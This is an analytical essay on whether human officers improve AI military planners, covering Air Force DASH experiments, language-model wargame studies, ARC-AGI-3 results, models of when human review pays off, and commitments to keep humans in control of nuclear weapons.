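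As an example of what went wrong, Claude said the software might match a target with a heat-seeking weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. A battle manager with a weather report could catch this, so Claude expected to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future". But he also expected programmers to add such factors to the software later, after which a person would no longer be needed to catch this kind of error.

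The software, in turn, suggested things that people had overlooked. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. Someone in his position can learn a lot from the software's list but may struggle to spot its mistakes.

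### What the 97% measures

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and software each had to produce complete courses of action. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike, and others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The 97% and 48% figures come from this experiment.

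The 97% figure is for the best of several tools. The published accounts don't give scores for the others, so the typical tool may have had a much smaller lead over people, or none. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that the company behind the best tool had prepared extensively, putting all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written documents into something its software could use. Much of the human contribution therefore came before the experiment began, as it came before the game in late centaur chess.

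The 48% figure needs equally careful interpretation. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them problems outside that experience, with an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training who knew little about electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and data beforehand, but under pressure people forgot or misremembered parts of it, which the software did not. These conditions may be realistic, since staff would also face unfamiliar problems in a war, but we can't tell from the result how an experienced staff from all the services would have done.

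The Air Force judged the plans itself and counted those that were "viable and tactically valid". *The Machine Staff*, in War on the Rocks, explains this as meaning that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan can pass that test and still be what the enemy hopes for. The accounts do not report how many plans the judges reviewed, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

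Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant statements that language models sometimes produce. That is encouraging after the errors in the second experiment. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This makes it hard to know whether the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described.

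One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not finished. She was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools as she used them. DVIDS presents this growing trust as a success, which it would be if she and her colleagues trusted the software more when it was right than when it was wrong, but the account gives no figures on that.

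### Larger experiments in 2026

The next experiment, an Air Force trial called MASH in May 2026, linked three of the many decisions in a real plan. One tool identified what was on the battlefield, another matched it with suitable forces, and a third drafted courses of action. Different companies built the tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one job the week before, but could finish five or six in that time with the tool. This is one officer's impression after a week's practice. Ohlund said the early trends were similar to those of the previous trials, but analysts were still working on the data.

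Accuracy matters more when tools are linked, because one tool's mistake can spoil the steps that follow. Hypothetically, if each of the three tools were right 90% of the time and any mistake spoiled everything after it, the final plan would be sound only 73% of the time (0.9³). A person could check the first tool's output to keep errors from spreading, but that would slow down a process whose main attraction is speed. DefenseScoop's report does not mention any experiment comparing checks after every step with a check only at the end.

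Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes another DASH experiment, held in July 2026, in which tools recommended actions against targets and drafted courses of action. Henley reports that a Space Force officer led the crew and that the scenarios included mid-operation changes to the rules of engagement. The researchers again compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley gives no figures for speed or errors. Ohlund said the experiments now used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, and posed problems with no perfect answer. This makes the experiments more like a contest with a thinking enemy, although weighing trade-offs is different from facing an opponent who has studied your software.

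The military has started using AI planning tools before test results are complete. *The Machine Staff* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. In August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT for planning and logistics documents. After the third DASH experiment, Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The systems in service are therefore different ones, and we can't judge how well they work from his results.

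*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats a widely cited example in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. The comparison does not show whether the 20 chose better targets, or how much of the reduction in staff came from other changes since 2003.

### Language models as planners and as players

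Some researchers have used large language models to write the plans. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory presented COA-GPT ("COA" is the military abbreviation for "course of action"). A commander gives it the mission and a map, receives a draft within seconds, and can ask for changes. The researchers tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, where it produced good plans faster than programs that had learned by trial and error. The test compared it with other software, so it does not show whether the system plans better than an officer.

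*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, which discusses COA-GPT, warns about overfitting, where a model learns the details of past examples so closely that it performs worse in new situations. Success in one game scenario can't rule this out. The article argues that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them.

Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same players. The models and experts showed considerable overall agreement but differed on many individual choices, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

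These models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so their level of aggression is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A crisis game also has no set of correct answers to score decisions against. The experts might have been too cautious or too aggressive themselves, and a model that matched them exactly would have repeated their mistakes. The study can show that a model is a poor substitute for a particular group of people, but not that it makes worse decisions.

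The result about pacifists and sociopaths matters for another use of AI in planning. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that the Air Force intends to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, suggested building "personas of commanders and operators" to represent the confusion of war, and said that adversaries may think differently from Americans. A model that behaves much the same whatever personality it is given would imitate a foreign commander poorly. Newer models may do better, but someone should check this before officers practise against them, because the officers could otherwise become good at beating only the simulated enemy.

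### Where CSET expects trouble

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the limits of these systems in general. It accepts that they can help commanders but concentrates on three sources of trouble: a system's scope, the quality of its data, and how people interact with it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by the same researchers (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues), makes a related case and points out that developers have started advertising systems meant to act on battlefield data as well as analyse it.

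The DASH experiments contain an example of each problem. The first is scope, since a tool that scored 97% on unclassified data has not been shown to do the same on a real command network. The second is that its score depended on clean data, which an enemy would try to deny it. The third is how people interact with the system, which participants grew to trust more. *The Machine Staff* links the last two. An enemy can exploit officers' deference "without ever touching the software" by feeding it decoy formations and false signals, and a headquarters that has cut too many analysts may then process the false picture efficiently.

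CSET recommends thorough training and certification, and an officer in each unit who is responsible for the safe use of AI. That officer would record flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, as the services already do for accidents. The record would be more useful if it also covered overrides, including mistaken ones, because the value of a human check depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms.

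### Centaurs or minotaurs?

Paul Scharre argued for the centaur model because a human–machine team can combine the speed and precision of machines with the judgement and flexibility of people. He made an exception for actions that must happen faster than a person can react. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke expect AI to direct the people in many future teams, because computers are improving quickly at cognitive tasks, while robots are still poor at moving around and handling objects. People would therefore still do much of the work on the ground.

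The Air Force has designed its experiments around something like Scharre's arrangement. It wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans and recommendations, not an AI commander that orders the use of lethal force. The machines clearly supplied speed in the trials, which supports half of his argument. There is much less evidence that humans contributed valuable judgement, because nobody has published a measurement of what it added to the plans.

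The figures from the third experiment suggest that the answer could depend on how the person intervenes. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 plans from a tool that produces workable plans 97% of the time. The officer rejects half of the 30 unworkable plans but also 5% of the 970 workable ones, about 64 plans in all.

| What replaces a rejected plan | Unworkable plans left | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|
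| Nothing is rejected (tool alone) | 30 | 97.0% |
| The tool's next suggestion, workable 97% of the time | about 17 | 98.3% |
| The officer's own plan, workable 48% of the time | 48 | 95.2% |

The same officer improves the results by asking for another option but worsens them by writing one, so people who plan badly under pressure could still be useful critics. The second row probably overstates the improvement, because a tool that ignores cloud in its first suggestion may ignore it in the next one too. Telling the tool what was wrong would work better than just rejecting the plan.

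The evidence most relevant to the minotaur view is that software matched or beat people at planning tasks after only a week or two of programming. This supports Sparrow and Henschke's premise about thinking. It does not confirm their prediction, because the organisers kept people in charge and the experiments could not show whether people would give up control. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper's promise in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Under such a promise, humans remain responsible, but a machine can still do most of the choosing before an officer makes the final decision.

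IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes this argument about systems already in use. It predicts that effective human oversight will shrink as the systems improve, because the software structures the choice before a person sees it and its recommendations are hard to verify quickly. If a battle manager picks the first of 300 options every time, the pilots who carry it out are in practice following a machine's plan. An outside observer could not distinguish this minotaur from a centaur. The US Army War College brought Scharre and Sparrow together in June 2023 to discuss who would be in charge. A DASH experiment could supply some of the evidence they lacked if researchers removed the best option from the list, or put a bad one at the top, and counted how often the battle managers noticed.

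### The missing comparison

To find out whether people improve an AI planner, a trial would need three groups working on the same problems with the same prepared data and deadline: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the same AI. Judges would rate each plan without knowing where it came from, and a simulation would then play it out against an opponent. To test for exploits, the opponent would also need time to practise against a copy of the planner, as the attacker did with KataGo.

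The DASH researchers already have most of what they need to compare people, software and teams of both, including a baseline without tools, experienced battle managers and software that can work alone. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on how people performed with the tools, so some of the results may already exist but be unpublished.

Adding an enemy who exploits the planner would make the experiment harder to organise but could make the effect easier to detect. With ordinary problems, if the team raised the share of workable plans from 97% to 98.3%, each group would need about 1,040 plans for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. If an enemy's trap worked against the AI alone half the time, and adding an officer cut this to a quarter, about 27 plans in each group would be enough. Detecting either difference reliably would take roughly twice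 as many plans. A two-week experiment could still produce enough to test the enemy's trap, but probably not enough to detect the smaller difference on ordinary problems.

The Air Force is looking for software that could run such trials. In November 2025 it asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent every unit and can play against each other, against people, or alongside people. Losey's report on the plans does not mention comparing these three setups.

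The Marine Corps has planned a more direct contest, the Mindgame Tournament. In *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, Harper (2026) reports that it was due to run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and contractors would play simulated battles, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, against an AI that adapts its plans to its opponent's actions. Between games, they could use a language model to review their weaknesses. The organisers describe the AI as the adversary and do not mention human–AI teams. But the players, who were promised prizes, would have four months to look for ways to beat an AI planner. If they find a trick that works repeatedly, the Marines could give officers the same AI, have other players use the trick against them, and see whether the officers notice.

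## Does war differ from chess in ways that keep people useful?

People who expect humans to keep a lasting role in command often start from the fact that a war may lack the rules, score and end date that even a realistic wargame has. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in economic terms that AI makes statistical prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement, and that war may supply neither. They conclude that relying more on AI will make the human element in war more important.

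A news release from Georgia Tech divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from those data, a judgement about which action best serves one's goals and values, and the action itself. Good judgement would be more valuable if it were scarce, but officers would not necessarily have it. A difference between war and chess therefore helps the case for human command only if it gives people something to add. The case is weaker if nobody can tell good overrides of the AI from bad ones.

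### What the enemy hides

Both chess players see the whole board, whereas a commander sees reports about the enemy, some of which are late, wrong or planted. An officer can help by passing on information that never reached the planner, such as an ally's private doubts about an operation, much as the emergency doctor helps by reporting that a patient looks grey.

Machines can win despite hidden information, though. Poker programs have beaten leading professionals since 2017 without seeing their opponents' cards, partly by being unpredictable. Unpredictability matters in war too. Suppose an attacker can cross either of two equally good bridges, and the defender can guard only one. If the attacker's planner always chooses the northern bridge, an enemy with a copy of the planner will guard that bridge every time. If it chooses by coin toss instead, the attacker will get across half the time whatever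 the defender does. An officer who sometimes overrules the planner also makes it less predictable, but a random number generator does this better because people are bad at behaving randomly.

The enemy will also try to corrupt what the planner knows. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become targets, which seems right, but people are no safer from such attacks than software. In 1944 the Allies convinced German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais, and the Germans kept forces there after the Normandy landings began.

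Hidden information also makes bad overrides harder to discover. After the 2014 Freestyle Battle, Nickel could enter the missed queen check into Stockfish and show that it would have won. But an officer who stops a brigade from crossing a bridge may never learn whether there was a trap on the other side, and can go on believing that the override saved the brigade.

### Rules and aims that change

The rules of chess stay the same during a game, but during a war a government may suddenly forbid strikes across a border, or an ally may close its bases. Someone has to notice the change and make sure the plans reflect it.

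But many such changes arrive as written orders, which software can read at once. In the Air Force's third DASH experiment, the people forgot their written guidance under pressure. Officers may be more useful when nobody announces the change, as when an enemy starts using its drones in a new way. An officer might notice this from a few odd reports. But an officer who rejects a plan because "they don't fight like that any more" may be generalising from a chance event, and the next few battles may not show whether the officer was right.

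Chess players also agree on what winning means, while in war even people on the same side can disagree about it. Suppose a planner expects one plan to take a town in two days with 200 casualties, and another to take it in six days with 80. The quicker plan saves four days but causes 120 more casualties, or 30 for each day saved. A commander should choose it if they would accept more than 30 casualties to gain a day. The planner can calculate that number, but better data about the town won't settle whether a day is worth 30 casualties.

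A person could decide in advance how much of one goal to trade for another, and the planner might apply that rule more consistently than a tired officer would. This works well for routine decisions, but less well when a president and an allied prime minister want different things, or when people don't know what they will accept until they face the choice.

The planner can also settle the matter without anyone intending it to, for example by ranking plans by speed. According to an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the line between machine prediction and human judgement will become increasingly blurred.

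Overrides are especially hard to assess when people disagree about the aims. If an officer overrides the AI and chooses a slower plan, the delay does not prove the choice wrong, because the officer may have cared more about saving lives than time. That is a proper use of judgement, but an officer who misread the map can give the same explanation afterwards.

### Few past cases and no clear verdict

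A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself, but an army cannot replay a war to learn from it. *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a Strategy Bridge review of a book by Goldfarb and two other economists, explains that AI does best where data are plentiful and people have good reason to trust the predictions. It also warns against using data from the wrong setting, such as records of people driving Teslas to predict how soldiers will drive tanks. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) opens with a passage from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who thought no model of war could support a commander at all times because talent and genius "operate outside the rules".

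But officers also have few cases to learn from. No serving American officer has fought a navy as strong as China's. In a war with China, they would have to rely on history, exercises and analogy, and an AI planner can draw on more history than any of them has read.

The shortage of cases also makes it nearly impossible to find out whose overrides to trust. Suppose an officer's overrides are right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It would take about 96 overrides with known results for the difference to reach 1.96 standard errors. An officer who overruled the planner on two major plans in every campaign would need 48 campaigns.

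The results of most overrides are also unknown. A chess game ends with a score, but people may argue for decades about whether a campaign was wise. This could slow AI's progress in war, because there are few ways to check exactly whether a decision was correct. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that current reasoning models can automate work in fields they know well, as long as answers can be checked exactly.

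People, like AI systems, need feedback to improve. A plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, and a foolish plan sometimes works, so experience can make an officer more confident without making them more accurate. Slow and ambiguous results might keep people in command only because nobody can show that their involvement makes things worse.

### Do people handle novelty better?

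Several of these arguments assume that people cope better than machines with unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests a version of that claim with 135 puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the later levels combine rules the player discovered earlier.

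An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. It scores nothing on a level it fails, and later levels count for more. When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%.

The lead people had in March did not last. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model on 24 July. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A player would get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

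Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison because every model uses it, but the 99.9% is more relevant to a military, which would choose whichever setup worked best. With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI, even after AI learned to solve the games.

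The human record is less impressive than "humans solve 100%" suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. More than two people finished many of the games, but where only two did, one person chosen at random would have had about a 20% chance. The 100% describes what ten people could do between them, and a planner may have only one supervisor. The human baseline for each level also counts only the people who completed that level.

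*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and AI agents learn these games. It uses recordings of 64 people thinking aloud in 144 successful attempts, along with published records from language models.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules recognised before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3–11.3%, depending on the system |
| Successful attempts with an analogy from outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
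| Successful attempts with a rough description of a rule | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistaken beliefs about a rule that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

People and AI agents both corrected about three-quarters of their mistaken beliefs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. An AI agent compared another game to peg solitaire. People more often explored without a hypothesis, which could help when nobody knows what to look for, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. The comparison is limited because people don't say everything they think and the human records include only successes. Still, it gives no sign that people are especially good at recovering from a wrong first impression.

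Some evidence suggests that progress on ARC-AGI-3 overstates AI's progress in handling novelty in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Astra came later and could have been trained the same way, although the games used for official scores are private. In war, an enemy looking for an AI's weaknesses would try unfamiliar combinations of this kind.

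### What the puzzles leave out

ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to two of the difficulties attributed to war, unknown rules and a lack of similar cases. A player must learn both the rules and the goal from a few actions, and AI can now do this at least as well as a typical successful human. It is no longer safe to assume that an AI planner will be helpless whenever the situation is new.

The puzzles show much less about the other differences. In them, the same action in the same state always has the same result. The goal is hidden, but the designers have fixed it, and a level ends when the player reaches it. Inferring such a goal is different from deciding what a country should fight for. In one game Astra had to model guards and moving patrols, but these followed fixed rules and did not study Astra to deceive it. The games also do not advance until the player acts. Some let a player undo a move, and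 ARC Prize let its human testers restart a level, but a commander who has lost a brigade can do neither.

ARC Prize says the benchmark does not represent how complex and open-ended the real world is. That is a reason to be cautious about AI planners, but it is not evidence that officers would do better in the situations the games omit. A useful experiment would give officers and an AI planner the same unfamiliar conflict, with an opponent free to lie and change its methods, and compare how quickly each noticed the lies and changes.

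### When a review is worth the time

A person can help only if they have time to act. Suppose a missile is 60 seconds from its target, and an interceptor must launch at least 25 seconds before impact. If the system takes five seconds to identify the missile, a person has 30 seconds to check the identification. If the check usually takes 20 seconds but takes more than 30 one time in 20, the interceptor will launch too late against 5% of real missiles.

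We can add this risk to the earlier formula for overrides. Here p covers recommendations that are wrong for any reason, not only exploited ones, while c, H, f and W keep their meanings. Let q be the chance that the review makes a sound action too late, and L the loss when that happens. Review pays if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × (f × W + q × L)

The left side is what the review saves. The right side is what it costs through false alarms and delay.

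The first example is a campaign plan, with invented numbers. A planner proposes moving a division. The order must go out within six hours, and a review takes three. About 4% of such plans are seriously wrong. The reviewers catch half of those, and each catch prevents 500 casualties. They also send back 5% of the sound plans, and each of these mistakes causes 20 casualties. There is a 2% chance that the enemy moves sooner than expected and the delay causes 100 casualties. On average, the review prevents 0.04 × 0.5 × 500 = 10 casualties per plan and causes 0.96 × (0.05 × 20 + 0.02 × 100) ≈ 2.9, so it is clearly worthwhile.

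In the interceptor example, suppose 10% of the apparent missiles are friendly aircraft with two people aboard, and the crew recognise 80% of them. Assume that the crew never reject a real missile by mistake, but that checking makes them launch late against 5% of real missiles, and that each late launch leads to 20 deaths on the ground. The check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16 lives per alarm and loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. It does more harm than good unless the crew launch late against fewer than about 0.9% of real missiles.

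The same check would be worth its delay where airliners are flying, so speed is not the only consideration. If airliners carrying 200 people account for only 1% of alarms, the check saves 1.6 lives per alarm and loses 0.99.

Faster planning software can leave less time for review, because an enemy who can plan in one hour instead of ten may act before a three-hour review is over. But the software also saves its users time that they can spend checking its plans. At the speeds recorded in the third DASH experiment, a team that spent ten minutes reviewing the software's plan would still finish about eight minutes sooner than people working alone. Trucks and ships don't move faster when a computer plans the route, and a staff can review an order while the division prepares to carry it out.

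### Missiles, campaigns and nuclear weapons

The argument from speed is therefore strongest for tactical defence. During a missile salvo, requiring a person to approve each launch by the defence system may cause more deaths than it prevents. The person can instead decide beforehand where and when the system may fire by itself, watch for signs of failure, and switch it off.

Planning a campaign usually takes days or weeks, and officers can use that time to question assumptions, ask for reconnaissance or consult an ally. But more time does not guarantee that they will find anything useful. Correspondence chess players have days for every move, yet their ideas became less productive as engines improved.

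A government considering first use of nuclear weapons during a conventional war might have days to decide. After a warning of incoming missiles, a leader who wanted to launch before they landed would have only minutes, because a land-based intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

Even then, checking the warning is the better choice under the formula. Launching on a false warning starts a nuclear war, whereas a country with missile submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate if the warning is true. Leaders who fear losing their weapons or their ability to give orders will see delay as more dangerous, and that fear is the best argument for a faster response. A country could reduce that fear more safely by protecting its weapons and communications than by removing the check.

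On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov used a general idea about how wars begin, which was not in the satellite data. No missiles arrived, so his override was soon shown to be right, which is unusual. But one success can't show how often officers would dismiss a true warning, and a modern system could include Petrov's reasoning.

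### Reasons that do not depend on winning

Even if an AI planner won more often without people, a government might accept somewhat worse results so that people still make some of the decisions.

People remain useful in war partly because they can be held responsible. An officer who orders an attack can explain it, resign over it or stand trial for it, but an AI planner can't. This alone doesn't require a person to approve every plan, because a government could hold the commander who switched on the planner responsible. But the less a commander could foresee or control, the less fair it is to blame them, as Hawley argued about the officer in the second Patriot shootdown. A person who approves plans too fast to understand them adds little beyond someone for the public to blame.

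The laws of war add more definite duties. Those who plan an attack must try to distinguish civilians from combatants, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a judgement about values, like the choice between the two plans for the town, and many lawyers think a person has to make it. The best reply is that these laws exist to protect civilians, so if a machine reliably caused fewer civilian deaths, insisting on a human decision could defeat their purpose. That reply depends on evidence that the machine causes fewer civilian deaths in the kind of war being fought.

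American policy has been compatible with both views. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve every shot, and the word "appropriate" allows different rules for missile defence and for an attack on a city.

Political authority is a third reason to keep people involved. An AI planner might correctly predict that seizing an island would succeed, and an elected government could still decide not to fight for it. The government's right to decide comes from the voters, not from skill at forecasting. Governments delegate many military decisions, and could delegate some to a planner, but they can take back an officer's powers at any time. If nobody could stop the planner, the government would lose its authority even if the planner always chose well.

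Governments have been most explicit about human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no means of verification. It also covered only the decision to use the weapons, so a leader could comply by approving a launch that a machine had recommended, based on a warning that only machines had checked. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further. It committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover an officer in Petrov's position as well as the president, but a later administration can replace such a review without asking Congress.
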